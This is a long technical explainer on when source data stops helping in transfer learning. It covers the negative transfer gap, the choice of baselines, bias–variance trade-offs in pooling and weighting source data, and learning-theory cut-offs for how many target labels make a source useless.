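# When source data stops helping: the breakeven point of transfer learning under distribution shift and scarce labels

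## What does it mean for a source dataset to stop helping?

Transfer learning uses data from one setting, the source, or a model trained on that data, to improve performance in another setting, the target. People use it when labels are scarce. A label is the correct answer for an example, such as the disease visible in a scan, and getting one usually means paying an expert. A hospital with forty labelled scans may therefore start from a network already trained to recognise everyday objects in a million photographs. This often works very well. But if the source and target differ too much, the model can perform worse than one trained on the forty scans alone. Researchers call this negative transfer.

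Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, trace the first study of the problem in machine learning to 2005, when Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues, in *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*, tried to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation. Twenty-one people, eight from a military exercise and 13 from academic settings, supplied 3,966 labelled examples. Each example had 15 features describing the inviter, the proposed meeting and any meetings it clashed with. For each experiment the researchers picked one person as the target, kept back 100 of that person's examples for testing, and trained on only 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the rest. The source data was all the examples from one or more of the other people.

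Rosenstein and colleagues started with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that estimates how often each feature value occurs with each answer and combines the estimates as if the features were independent. The crude way to borrow data is to merge everyone's examples and fit one such classifier. They instead built a hierarchical version with separate parameters for the source person and the target person. It assumes that each matching pair of parameters comes from a common distribution with an unknown mean and a small variance, so learning starts by presuming that the two people are alike. As data come in, the estimated variance can shrink, which pulls the two people's parameters closer together, or grow, which lets them differ more.

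Borrowing from a similar person worked clearly better than training on the target person's examples alone, but in many pairs the two people were too different and borrowing made the predictions worse. Both effects shrank as the number of target examples rose towards 32.

The harm is striking because the hierarchical method could in principle discover that two people differ and stop tying them together. It did almost always match or beat simply merging their data. But the evidence that two people differ has to come partly from the target person's own examples, and two or four invitations contain very little of it. By the time there are enough examples to reject a bad source, there are nearly enough to do without source data altogether. The study could not establish how different two people must be before transfer does harm, because it had no measure of similarity separate from the transfer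 results.

### Kinds of shift and ways of borrowing

A distribution is the probability of each combination of an input X and a label Y, written P(X, Y). Distribution shift is any difference between the source's distribution and the target's. Since P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X), the two can differ in how often each input occurs, P(X), in how likely each label is for a given input, P(Y | X), or in both.

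Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the rule that maps inputs to labels stays the same. One person's calendar is full of laboratory meetings and another's of military briefings, but both would give the same reply to the same invitation. Concept shift is a change in the rule, so that one person accepts an invitation the other would decline. Under covariate shift the source labels remain correct for the target, so *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) treats a source-trained classifier as valid on target inputs. In practice, a model with limited capacity may still use that capacity on inputs that are rare in the target. Under concept shift some source labels are wrong for the target, and collecting more source data only repeats the errors. Real dataset pairs tend to mix the two kinds of shift, and the meeting study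 did not try to separate them.

Label scarcity is usually measured in labels per class, k, because a hundred labels go much further with two classes than with fifty. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, use the standard phrase "n-way k-shot" for a task with n classes and k labelled examples of each. A 5-way 1-shot task has five labelled examples in all, and a 20-way 5-shot task has a hundred. The meeting study used at most 32 training examples across two classes, an average of 16 per class.

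The most direct way to borrow from source data is pooling, which means training on source and target examples together. In *When to Transfer*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin (2025) use the simplest form of pooling. They add a chosen number of source examples to the target examples and fit a single linear model to all of them. One can also give the source examples less weight.

Source data can hurt a model even when it is given little weight. In *Transfer Learning for Avian Bioacoustics under Sparse Positive Labels*, Patel and Yin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the output of a pretrained audio network to assign 234 labels, mostly for which species is calling, to five-second outdoor recordings. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks the recordings that contain a species above those that do not. Training on the target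 recordings alone gave 0.491. Adding examples from a collection of Neotropical recordings lowered the score to 0.466, although each added example had only a fiftieth of the weight of a target example. But on the 19 labels that the collection covers, the score rose from 0.349 to 0.444. The collection is worth adding for someone who cares only about those species but not for someone surveying the whole list, so one has to decide which labels count before judging a source.

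In pretraining, the network first learns from the source, and the practitioner then adapts its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) to the target. A linear probe freezes the pretrained network and trains only a final linear layer on the target examples. Fine-tuning continues to adjust all the weights. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares the options on a toy problem with 600 source images and 30 target images. A small network trained from random weights on the 30 target images alone averaged 63.6% accuracy over eight runs. A linear probe reached 69.5% and fine-tuning 76.7%, even though the target task included cats and trucks and the source images had neither. Fine-tuning used steps about thirty times smaller for the pretrained layers than for the final layer, because large steps on 30 images would have destroyed most of what the network had learned from the source.

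### The negative transfer gap

"The source made things worse" is an incomplete statement until one adds what the result was worse than. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, supplied the definition that much later work has adopted. Let S be the source data and T the target data. Let A be a learning method, which takes in data and returns a model, and let R be the expected error of a model on the target distribution. Then

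negative transfer gap = R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T)),

where ∅ means that the method receives no source data. A positive gap is negative transfer. Cherkaoui and colleagues work with the same difference the other way round and call it the transfer gain, so there a positive number is good news.

The definition compares the same method, A, with and without the source data. If it instead compared the best possible method with the source to the best possible method without it, negative transfer would be impossible, as Wang and colleagues prove. A method given the source data can discard them and proceed exactly as the best target-only method does, so the lowest error achievable with the source is never higher than the lowest achievable without it. The meeting study, however, found plenty of negative transfer.

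It also fails to compromise by comparing a particular method that has access to the source data with the best possible method that lacks it. Nobody can compute the best possible error, so nobody could check whether negative transfer had occurred. A bad method that ignores the source would also count as a case of negative transfer. If such a method got 30% of target cases wrong and the best possible method got 10% wrong, the comparison would attribute the 20-point difference to data that the method never used.

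The remaining option is to run the same method twice, with the source data and without it. Harm therefore depends on both the source and the method. A colleague's old invitations may make a classifier that pools all the data much less accurate but barely affect a hierarchical one.

Holding the method fixed can be difficult, though. One of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested trains a network to produce features from which a second network cannot tell source inputs from target inputs. Without a source, there is nothing to align the target features with, so their baseline used the labelled target examples in place of the source, which is reasonable but not the only option. Fine-tuning raises a similar difficulty because the very small learning steps that suit weights learned from the source would probably work very poorly for a network that starts from random weights. A fair baseline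 therefore needs its own settings.

### Two baselines that can give opposite verdicts

With pretrained networks, the target-only baseline is also easy to confuse with training from scratch. Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only target data. The target-only baseline leaves out only the source dataset under study, so it may still start from a generic pretrained network. For their photographs, Wang and colleagues used a baseline that started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images.

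In *From pre-training to downstream performance*, Krones (2026) compares networks trained to detect 14 findings in chest X-rays. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Some then had an extra stage of pretraining on 100,000 medical images before the final fine-tuning. The scores are AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with the finding above a random one without it, so chance is 0.5.

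| Starting weights | Source stage | AUC on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0.648 |
| Random | Chest CT scans | 0.757 |
| ImageNet | None | 0.778 |
| ImageNet | Chest CT scans | 0.761 |
| ImageNet | Chest X-rays from another collection | 0.804 |

Anyone who sets the fourth row beside the first will conclude that CT scans are an excellent source, worth 0.11 of AUC. But the network in the fourth row had started from ImageNet, and ImageNet without any CT scans gave 0.778. The CT stage cost it a little under 0.02, which is about five times the spread between repeated runs. That is negative transfer. The extra stage as such was not to blame, because the same procedure with the same number of X-rays from another collection raised the score. Nor are CT scans useless in general, since they helped the network that had nothing else to start from. (Krones had some 75,000 labelled X-rays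 for fine-tuning, so the example clears up a matter of bookkeeping and does not locate the breakeven point for a clinic with forty.)

Researchers currently use both baselines. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (2025) describes negative transfer as doing worse than training from scratch. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also compare each source with no pretraining, and find that sources from a different visual domain raise accuracy by an average of 23.75 percentage points across eight image datasets. Training from scratch is the right comparison for them because they want to measure what pretraining is worth. The two baselines are the same when the model uses no other pretraining besides the source under study. But a model trained from random weights on a handful of labelled images is a very weak baseline, so a source can beat it by 20 points and still be a worse choice than a generic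 pretrained network that anyone can download for free.

### The breakeven point as a boundary

The breakeven point is where the negative transfer gap equals zero. For a given method, it depends on the size of the shift, the number of target labels and the amount of source data, so it is a boundary in three dimensions between settings where the source helps and settings where it harms. With any two of these quantities fixed, one can look for the value of the third at which the source stops helping. Much of the apparent disagreement in the literature arises because studies vary different quantities.

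The amount of source data is the easiest of the three factors to overlook, but a source that helps in small amounts can hurt in larger ones. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*. In one of their simulated problems, with 100 target examples and a moderate shift, target error fell as they pooled in the first source examples, reached its lowest point at 28, and then rose. The breakeven point lies somewhere beyond 28, where the error climbs back to its level with the 100 target examples alone. Later work has found that the amount of source data also matters in pretraining. In the mathematical model of fine-tuning in *Features are fate* (2024), the size of the source dataset moves the boundary between positive and negative transfer. Cherkaoui and colleagues use a statistical test to decide how many source examples to admit.

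Source data does not always become harmful when the gap reaches zero. In the meeting study, when the people were similar, the benefit of borrowing shrank because the target examples had made the source data unnecessary. Using the source at that point wastes some computing time but does no damage. In other cases, the gap passes zero and the source data makes performance worse.

More target labels can make a source dataset more likely to hurt or more likely to help. They improve the baseline, which leaves less for the source to add. Wang and colleagues found that, with a partly corrupted source, one standard method went from helping to hurting as target labels increased. But labels also make it easier to work out which parts of the source to trust. Rosenstein and colleagues saw harm fade with more target examples, very likely because their model could rely less on the source as evidence accumulated,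 and because 32 examples can outweigh a misleading assumption that two cannot.

Negative transfer almost never occurs when there are no target labels, because the baseline is so weak. A method that has only unlabelled target inputs cannot learn which class is which. On a task with 31 classes it will be right about 3% of the time, and nearly any source improves on that. Wang and colleagues saw no negative transfer without target labels even when they had replaced the labels of 90% of the source examples at random. A model that beats this baseline may still be useless, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, nobody can compute its gap from the baseline without labelled target data.

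One exception is a source whose rule is the reverse of the target's, which would do worse than guessing. A more practical exception has arisen with models that can classify without any labelled examples of the task. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, assigns an image to whichever class name fits it best. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a version of CLIP on 33 datasets, where it averaged 51.1% accuracy with no target labels, far better than guessing. After they fine-tuned it on ImageNet, its accuracy fell on the datasets least like ImageNet. Across all 33, the change in accuracy had a correlation of −0.76 with their measure of distance from ImageNet.

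## Why can the same source data help at first and then hurt?

Adding source examples to a small target sample makes an estimate steadier, because it uses more data, but also pulls it towards the value that is right for the source. Variance measures how much an estimate would change from one random sample to the next. Bias is the distance between the true target value and the average estimate over many samples. The expected squared error equals the variance plus the square of the bias, so source data helps as long as it reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias. Both changes depend on the amount of source data.

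### Averaging two clinics

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) describes a hospital that has used all its own training records and can add those of any of 11 other hospitals. Most of the difficulty is already present in the simpler problem of estimating a single number. Suppose a clinic, the target, wants to know the average blood pressure of its patients and has measured n of them. Another clinic, the source, has measured m patients, but its true average differs by D, the offset. At both clinics, individual patients vary around their clinic's average with variance s².

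If the target clinic uses only its own patients, its expected squared error is s²/n. If it pools all n + m measurements into one average, the source patients make up a share m/(n + m) of the total and shift the estimate by that share of D:

pooled error = s²/(n + m) + (m/(n + m))² D².

The variance has fallen by s²m/(n(n + m)), and pooling wins when this saving exceeds the squared bias. Dividing both sides by m²/(n + m)² leaves the condition

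D² < s²(1/n + 1/m).

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the two clinics' sample averages. Pooling therefore helps exactly when the true offset is smaller than one standard error of that difference. Even at the breakeven point, a standard significance test at the 5% level would detect the offset only about 17% of the time.

Suppose s = 1 and D = 0.25, so the offset is a quarter of the typical variation between patients. With unlimited source data, 1/m vanishes and the breakeven point is n = 1/D² = 16. The pooled average then equals the source average, whose squared error of 0.0625 is the same as that of the average of 16 target patients. With m = 50, the breakeven point rises to about 23. With m = 10, pooling helps for any number of target patients, because ten source patients shift a large average too little to cancel the small reduction in variance.

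One can also hold the target sample at n = 64 and add source patients:

| Source patients (m) | Variance | Squared bias | Pooled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0156 | 0 | 0.0156 |
| 9 | 0.0137 | 0.0009 | 0.0146 |
| 21 | 0.0118 | 0.0038 | 0.0156 |
| 100 | 0.0061 | 0.0232 | 0.0293 |
| 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0552 | 0.0561 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The first source patient already lowers the variance. The squared bias grows with the square of the source's share, so it is negligible while that share is small but dominates as the share grows. By 21 source patients, the bias has cancelled the entire benefit.

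*A Theoretical Framework for Data Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same curve for a much wider class of models, assuming large samples and a source whose parameters are close to the target's. In the notation of the clinics, the error turns upwards only if nD²/s² is above 0.5, and it is lowest at n/(2nD²/s² − 1) source examples. With D = 0.25, the turn requires more than 8 target patients, and with 64 target patients the error is lowest at about 9 source examples. Between 8 and 16 target patients, the error falls and then rises, but it never climbs back to the target-only error. A rising error is therefore not enough to show negative transfer, because it may only mean that more source data was added than was ideal.

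### How much weight the source deserves

Pooling lets the number of patients decide how much each clinic counts, and nothing makes that the right choice. Suppose instead that the source average gets a weight w and the target average gets 1 − w. The expected squared error becomes

(1 − w)² s²/n + w²(s²/m + D²),

and it is lowest at

w = (s²/n) / (s²/n + s²/m + D²).

Chen, Owen and Shi (2013) derived this weight in *Data enriched linear regression* for a problem at Google, which had a small, carefully sampled panel of consumers and could add a much larger panel of volunteers. The best weight is never zero, even if the source is terrible. A small weight w on the source reduces the variance from the target sample roughly in proportion to w, while the error added by the source grows only with w², so a small enough weight always lowers the total error.

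With 64 target patients and unlimited source data, the best weight on the source is 0.2 and the error is 0.0125, against 0.0156 for the target patients alone and 0.0625 for the source alone. It would take 80 target patients to reach an error of 0.0125 without the source, so the source adds the equivalent of 16 patients. Chen and colleagues show that the best weighting of an unlimited source always adds s²/D² effective target examples, however many target examples there already are. Sixteen extra patients would cut the error by 80% for a clinic with four of its own, but by only about 0.16% for a clinic with ten thousand.

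The weight does not have to be exact. The error is a parabola in w, so any weight between zero and twice the best one beats the target-only average. In this example, that means any weight between 0 and 0.4. A clinic that knows only an upper limit on the offset can use the best weight for that limit and still be sure of a gain. If it knows D exactly, including the direction, it can do better still by subtracting D from every source measurement and treating the results as its own. Source data with a known offset can therefore always help, and the harm comes from not knowing the offset.

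Anyone with too few target patients to estimate their average reliably also has too few to estimate the offset by comparing the two sample averages. As Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, when the samples are independent, the difference between their averages varies at least as much as the target average does. The hierarchical classifier had the same problem with two or four meeting invitations.

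A result that Charles Stein published in 1956 implies that, for estimating a single average, no method beats the target-only average at every possible offset. Chen and colleagues simulated several methods with 100 target points and 1,000 source points. One pooled the samples unless a significance test detected a difference. Others chose the weight by cross-validation, which tests each candidate weight on target points held back from the fit, or by putting the estimated offset into the formula for w. All of them had lower error than the target-only average when the offset was close to zero, but none did at every offset. Among the data-driven methods, the significance test had the highest maximum error and the formula had the lowest.

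Even an unrelated source can improve a model with many parameters. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, explain this with Stein's paradox. If one estimates three or more averages at once and counts only the total squared error, a method that moves all of them towards an arbitrary point, by an amount chosen from the data, beats the plain averages. Oberst and colleagues note that this guarantee covers only the total error, not the error of any particular average.

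### A classifier whose error can be calculated

De Silva and colleagues found that error falls and then rises in classification too. In the simulated problem where 28 source examples gave the lowest error, each input is a single number from one of two classes. In the target, the classes are normally distributed with means −μ and +μ and the same standard deviation σ. The source is the same but shifted right by Δ. The classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, which here places a threshold halfway between the averages of the two classes.

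The ideal threshold is 0 for the target and Δ for the source. With n target and m source examples pooled, and with units chosen so that σ = 1, the fitted threshold has an average position b = mΔ/(n + m) and a variance v = 1/(n + m). These are the bias and variance of the pooled blood-pressure average, with Δ in the role of D. The expected share of target cases that the classifier gets wrong is

½ [Φ((b − μ)/√(1 + v)) + Φ((−b − μ)/√(1 + v))],

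where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Each of the two terms is the error rate for one class. Moving the threshold to the right increases the errors in one class by more than it reduces them in the other.

In their main example, n = 100, μ = 5, σ = 10 and Δ = 1.6. The formula for two averages puts the lowest error near 24 source examples, where the curve is almost flat, and the breakeven point near 64. The effect is tiny. With these values, the error formula gives 30.94% with no source data, 30.93% at the best amount and 31.08% with unlimited source data. Even a perfectly placed threshold would get 30.85% wrong. The example proves that error can fall and then rise as source data is added, but it gives no reason to expect a large effect in practice.

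When De Silva and colleagues made the classes overlap more (μ = 6, σ = 16), adding source data first lowered and then raised the target error even with 500 target examples, so the pattern is not confined to very small samples. They knew of no earlier result that predicted such a curve, though for simple averages it follows from an error formula that Chen and colleagues published ten years before. For their main example, De Silva and colleagues also calculated a well-known upper limit on target error from learning theory. It was far above the true error and did not dip where the true error did.

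### Falling and rising error in image classifiers

Neural networks have no such formula, so De Silva and colleagues trained convolutional networks on a fixed set of target images mixed with more and more source images. They treated every image alike, as if they did not know that the dataset was a mixture. The images came from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which are standard collections of small photographs and handwritten digits, and from PACS and DomainNet, which contain the same kinds of object in different styles, such as photographs and sketches.

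| Target task | Target images per class | Source images | Target error as source images increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird or cat, CIFAR-10 | 50 | The same classes, rotated | Falls for small angles, falls and then rises for larger ones |
| Frog or horse, CIFAR-10 | 50 | The same classes, blurred | Falls for slight blur, falls and then rises for heavy blur |
| Ten digits, MNIST | 10 | Rotated digits | Falls and then rises for larger angles |
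| Dog, elephant or horse photographs, PACS | 10 | Sketches | Falls and then rises |
| Ten classes, CIFAR-10 | 10 | ImageNet pictures of the same classes | Falls throughout |

The rotation and blur tests best isolate the effect of the shift, because the researchers controlled its size and nothing else differed between source and target. They also excluded rotated or blurred copies of the target images from the source data, so the source could not help merely by repeating the target examples.

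For most of these curves, the evidence shows that error eventually rises as source data is added, but not that it exceeds the error with no source data, which would be negative transfer. For example, with images rotated by 60 or 135 degrees, error was higher with 20 source images per target image than with a smaller number. The clearest case of negative transfer came from a smaller network with the 135-degree rotation, where error was higher with 50 source images per target image than with none.

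The images in the last row of the table came from ImageNet but showed the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 and were shrunk to the same size. Adding them kept reducing the error, though more slowly than adding more CIFAR-10 images did. Under the formula for two averages, the shift may be small enough for the error to keep falling indefinitely, or the turning point may lie beyond the largest number of images tested.

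Source data that differed more in content from the target data also helped at first and then hurt. De Silva and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five two-class tasks and used each as a source for each of the others, which gives 20 pairs. For example, a network learning to separate birds from cats might also be trained on ships and trucks, with ships given the same label as birds and trucks the same label as cats. Surprisingly, small amounts of such data helped. Very likely the network learned something general about edges and shapes from it before the conflicting labels began to matter.

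The number of target examples changed the shape of the curve. When there were few, the error fell and then rose as source data was added, in the simulated problem, on rotated digits and on a 40-class animal task from DomainNet. When there were more, the dip shrank or vanished, and in some cases the error rose from the start. The two clinics behave similarly. With D = 0.25, the best number of source patients approaches 8 and the breakeven number approaches 16 as n grows. Eight extra patients hardly change an average of a thousand, so the dip would be invisible on a graph. A large target sample also limits the damage, since it takes many source examples to outweigh it.

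### Why the usual remedies leave the rise in place

De Silva and colleagues found that standard training practices did not stop source data from eventually hurting when the learner could not tell which examples came from the source. Their target was birds and cats, with 100 images in all, and their source was ships and trucks. Data augmentation, meaning random cropping and flipping of the images during training, lowered the error overall, but the error still rose as the number of source images grew. The same happened with pretraining on 14,000 ImageNet pictures of birds and cats, followed by a linear probe and then fine-tuning on the mixture. Even tuning the training settings on a validation set of pure target images did not remove the rise, and someone unaware of the mixture could not assemble such a set. Bias would explain this, because the remedies help the network learn from whatever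 data it gets, but a ship labelled as a bird still counts as much as a bird.

If one does know which images come from the source, one can weight them. De Silva and colleagues gave the average loss on target images a weight α and the average loss on source images 1 − α, and searched for the best α. With the best α, the rise disappeared. When they also used augmentation on the birds and cats, even α = ½ was enough. The weights would make no difference if both losses reached zero, but in practice the losses never quite do, even though a large network can fit every training image almost perfectly.

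The best α was often very close to 1 but never equal to it, which the paper interprets as evidence that even a very different source brings some benefit. That agrees with the formula for w. But the search did not include α = 1, so it could not have shown that a source was worthless. The search also needs held-out target images, which are scarce.

Later studies have supported weighting. Jain and colleagues tested it on the task of telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, with IMDB reviews as the target and Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the source. Adding more source reviews could make the classifier worse without weights, but with the best weight, the error kept falling as either kind of data increased.

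In *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) prove under large-sample assumptions that all the available source data should be used once the weights are right. Several of them had argued in 2025 for limiting the number of source examples. The two recommendations are compatible because the 2025 limit applies when each source example counts as much as a target example. In the notation used for the clinics, the new rule gives each source example a weight of 1/(1 + mD²/s²) relative to a target example. The whole source dataset therefore never counts for more than s²/D² target examples, which is 16 for the clinics.

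The rule requires an estimate of the offset, so they first train on the target data alone, compare the result with models trained on the sources, and update the weights as training continues. With ten labels per class, this improved average accuracy over strong competing methods by 1.3% on DomainNet and 1.4% on Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects. The gains are modest, as expected when the weights depend on an offset estimated from so few labels.

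More source data cannot settle the matter either. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, study classifiers whose source boundary may be tilted relative to the target's by an unknown amount of at most τ. Let r be the strength of the part of the source signal that points in the target's direction. They prove that, up to constant factors, the best achievable error is what one would get from

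n + m r²/(1 + mτ²)

target examples. As m grows, the source's contribution levels off at r²/τ², much as the other clinic's patients never became worth more than s²/D². Someone with unlimited source data would know the source boundary perfectly and still not know which way the target boundary lies from it.

Weighting also has a limit, which Chen and Feng show with a case in which the source labels are systematically the reverse of the target's. Someone who knows this can flip the labels and obtain an accurate classifier. If they keep the original labels and only choose how much each example counts, they do exponentially worse, even with perfect knowledge of the reversal, whenever the target sample is at most half the size of the source sample. The proof covers only support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel. In the extreme case where every training example has the wrong label for the target,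 no choice of non-negative weights can produce the right answer.

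## How many target labels make source data useless, according to learning theory?

The formulas for the two clinics are exact, but they cover only one simple estimate. Learning theory provides bounds, which are less exact but apply to whole families of models. An upper bound limits how badly a given method can do, and a lower bound limits how well any method can do on the hardest problem of a given kind. For either type, there can be a number of target labels beyond which more source data no longer improves the bound.

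### A bound with a cut-off

The best-known number of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), who derived it in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They study a method that picks, from a family of two-class classifiers, the one with the lowest weighted training error:

α × (error on target examples) + (1 − α) × (error on source examples).

At α = 1 the method ignores the source, and at α = 0 it ignores the target. Suppose there are n target examples and m source examples. The excess target error is the amount by which the chosen classifier's target error exceeds that of the best classifier in the family. Leaving out some constants and a logarithm, it is at most

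2√(d[α²/n + (1 − α)²/m]) + 2(1 − α)A.

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures the family's complexity as the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, d equals the number of features plus one. The first term accounts for the error from having limited data, and the second for the error from training partly on the wrong distribution, where A measures how wrong that distribution is.

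If unlabelled data is plentiful, A is the sum of two quantities. The first is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between the share of source inputs on which the pair disagrees and the share of target inputs on which it disagrees. Unlabelled examples are enough to estimate it. The second is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves. It is large when the domains need different rules, and estimating it requires target labels.

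To find the cut-off, start at α = 1 and move a small weight w = 1 − α onto the source. The first term begins at 2√(d/n) and falls by about 2w√(d/n). The source sample adds almost nothing to it, because its contribution depends on w². The second term rises by 2wA. Source data therefore lowers the bound only if √(d/n) is greater than A, which means

n < d/A².

The bound is convex in α, so if a small step away from α = 1 does not lower it, no larger step will.

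Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, which puts the cut-off at about 3,130 target examples. Above that number, the bound is lowest when the method ignores the source, even if the source data is unlimited. Halving A to 0.3575 quadruples the cut-off to about 12,500. Underestimating A by 10% raises the cut-off by 23%.

They describe a second transition as well, in which a small source sample is not worth using even though n is below the cut-off. Their own formula for the best α contradicts this. It gives a value below 1 whenever n is less than d/A², however few source examples there are. With their values of d and A and 1,000 target examples, the formula gives these weights:

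| Source examples | Best total weight on the source | Weight of one source example relative to one target example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.43 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 28% | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 73% | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 92% | 0.12 |

Ten source examples together get very little weight because there are only ten, but each still counts almost half as much as a target example. The effect of having little source data is gradual. Ben-David and colleagues show the best α as a shade of grey, so 0.996 would look the same as 1, which may explain the second transition.

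### How far to trust the cut-off

Beyond the cut-off, source data no longer improves the guarantee, but the true error may behave differently. An upper bound therefore cannot establish Ben-David and colleagues' claim that using any source data beyond the cut-off gives suboptimal performance. In their example, the simplified bound at the cut-off equals 2A, or 1.43, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The figure of 3,130 also depends on leaving out the constants and the logarithm. Restoring them while keeping A at 0.715 moves the cut-off past 300,000.

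A also increases with label noise. Suppose the source and target are identical, and random labels make the best classifier wrong in 5% of cases in each. A is then 0.10, and with d = 1,601 the rule discards the source at 160,100 target examples, although each source example is just as useful as a target example.

The sharp cut-off is also a product of the bound. With unlimited source data, the best α jumps from 0 to 1 as n passes d/A². For the two clinics, the best source weight instead falls smoothly, from one half at 16 target patients to 1/11 at 160. It does so because the penalty for bias there grows with w², so a small enough weight always helps. In the bound, the penalty is 2wA and the benefit is also proportional to w, so whichever is larger at one weight is larger at every weight.

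The penalty is linear because the bound has to cover the worst case. Mixing in the source with weight w can change the apparent error of any classifier by up to wA. If a bad classifier looks better by wA and the best one looks worse by wA, the method may choose a classifier whose target error is 2wA higher than the best one's. This can happen when there are only a few classifiers to choose from and a small change in apparent error changes which one is chosen.

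When a boundary can move smoothly, a small mistake in placing it often adds much less error. In the tilted-boundary problem that Chen and Feng analyse, inputs near the target boundary are almost equally likely to have either label. If the boundary is slightly out of place, few inputs fall on the wrong side and misclassifying each one adds little error, so the total added error is roughly proportional to the square of the displacement. Their result therefore tapers like the one for the clinics, even though it concerns classification.

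### A test on product reviews

Ben-David and colleagues chose d and A in their example to resemble their experiments, which used Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, kitchenware and electronics. They trained linear classifiers to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, using counts of the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs. The target was always clothing. Each product type had 1,600 labelled reviews and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled ones.

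To estimate the distance between two product types, they trained a classifier to identify which type a review was about, and took higher accuracy to mean a greater distance. They treated the other part of A as zero because a classifier that recognises praise and complaints should work for any product. Measuring that part would have required so many labelled clothing reviews that they would not have needed the source data.

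They then varied α while changing the distance, the number of clothing reviews or the number of source reviews, one at a time. The test error had roughly the same curved shape as the bound, and the α that minimised the bound gave a low test error in each case. More distant products led to higher error. More clothing reviews lowered the error and moved the best α closer to 1.

These results support using the bound to choose a weight, but they do not confirm where the cut-off lies. Ben-David and colleagues present the curves for a distant source as an illustration of the cut-off, but they had only 1,600 labelled clothing reviews, about half of the 3,130 in their example. They warn that they had far too little data for the bound's numerical values to be meaningful. They also estimated a lower limit on the distance, whereas the theorem needs an upper limit.

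### If both domains have the same best classifier

The cut-off d/A² does not depend on the amount of source data, so with more target labels than that, adding source data does not help. This cut-off is too pessimistic when the same classifier is the best in the family for both domains. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) mostly assumes that it is. The assumption is similar to covariate shift, but it allows the label probabilities to differ between domains as long as the best classifier stays the same.

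They measure the shift with a transfer exponent. This is a number ρ such that, for some constant C, every classifier in the family satisfies

(excess target error)^ρ ≤ C × (excess source error).

The smallest such ρ gives the tightest bound. If ρ = 1, a classifier that gets closer to the best error on the source improves proportionally on the target. If ρ = 2 and C = 1, a classifier whose source error is 0.01 above the best could have a target error as much as 0.1 above the best.

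Suppose a clinic diagnoses a disease whenever a blood measurement exceeds some threshold, and has to learn the threshold from patients whose diagnosis is certain. At the target clinic, measurements are spread evenly. The source clinic sends most borderline patients elsewhere, so the number of its patients near any given measurement is proportional to that measurement's distance from the true threshold. If the learned threshold is off by a small amount t, it misdiagnoses a share of target patients proportional to t, but a share of source patients proportional to t², so the exponent is 2. With m source patients, the source error is around 1/m, which makes t around 1/√m. Only about √m target patients would be needed to locate the threshold equally well.

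In general, if the labels are equally noisy in both domains, m source examples count as roughly m^(1/ρ) target examples:

| Transfer exponent | 10,000 source examples count as | 1,000,000 source examples count as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1.5 | 464 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 22 | 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 32 |

These figures ignore constants and the complexity of the family, which can matter a lot. When the formula includes the VC dimension d, 10,000 source examples at exponent 2 count as 1,000 target examples if d = 100.

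Unlike the quantity A, the exponent also depends on the direction of transfer. If the clinic that turns borderline patients away is the target and the other clinic is the source, the exponent is 1/2, and 100 source patients count as about 10,000 target patients. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer. The source has more examples where the decision is difficult, so a model learns the threshold faster from source data than from target data.

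Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that for the hardest problems with a given exponent ρ of at least 1, no method can improve by more than a constant factor on the better of learning from the source alone and learning from the target alone. They also give a method that comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit without knowing ρ. Up to a constant factor, then, source data becomes useless once n exceeds about m^(1/ρ). But a constant factor can be worth having. If the two samples are identically distributed and equally large, discarding one can double the error, and the result is still optimal by the theorem's standard.

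The two theories can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. In one of Hanneke and Kpotufe's examples, target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the true threshold is ½. Half of the source inputs lie in the target's range and are as good as target examples, so 10,000 source examples are worth about 5,000 target ones. But thresholds at 0 and 1 give different labels to every target input and to only half of the source inputs, so A is ½. Since d = 1 for a single threshold, the cut-off d/A² is four target labels, after which the source would be discarded.

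### If the best models differ

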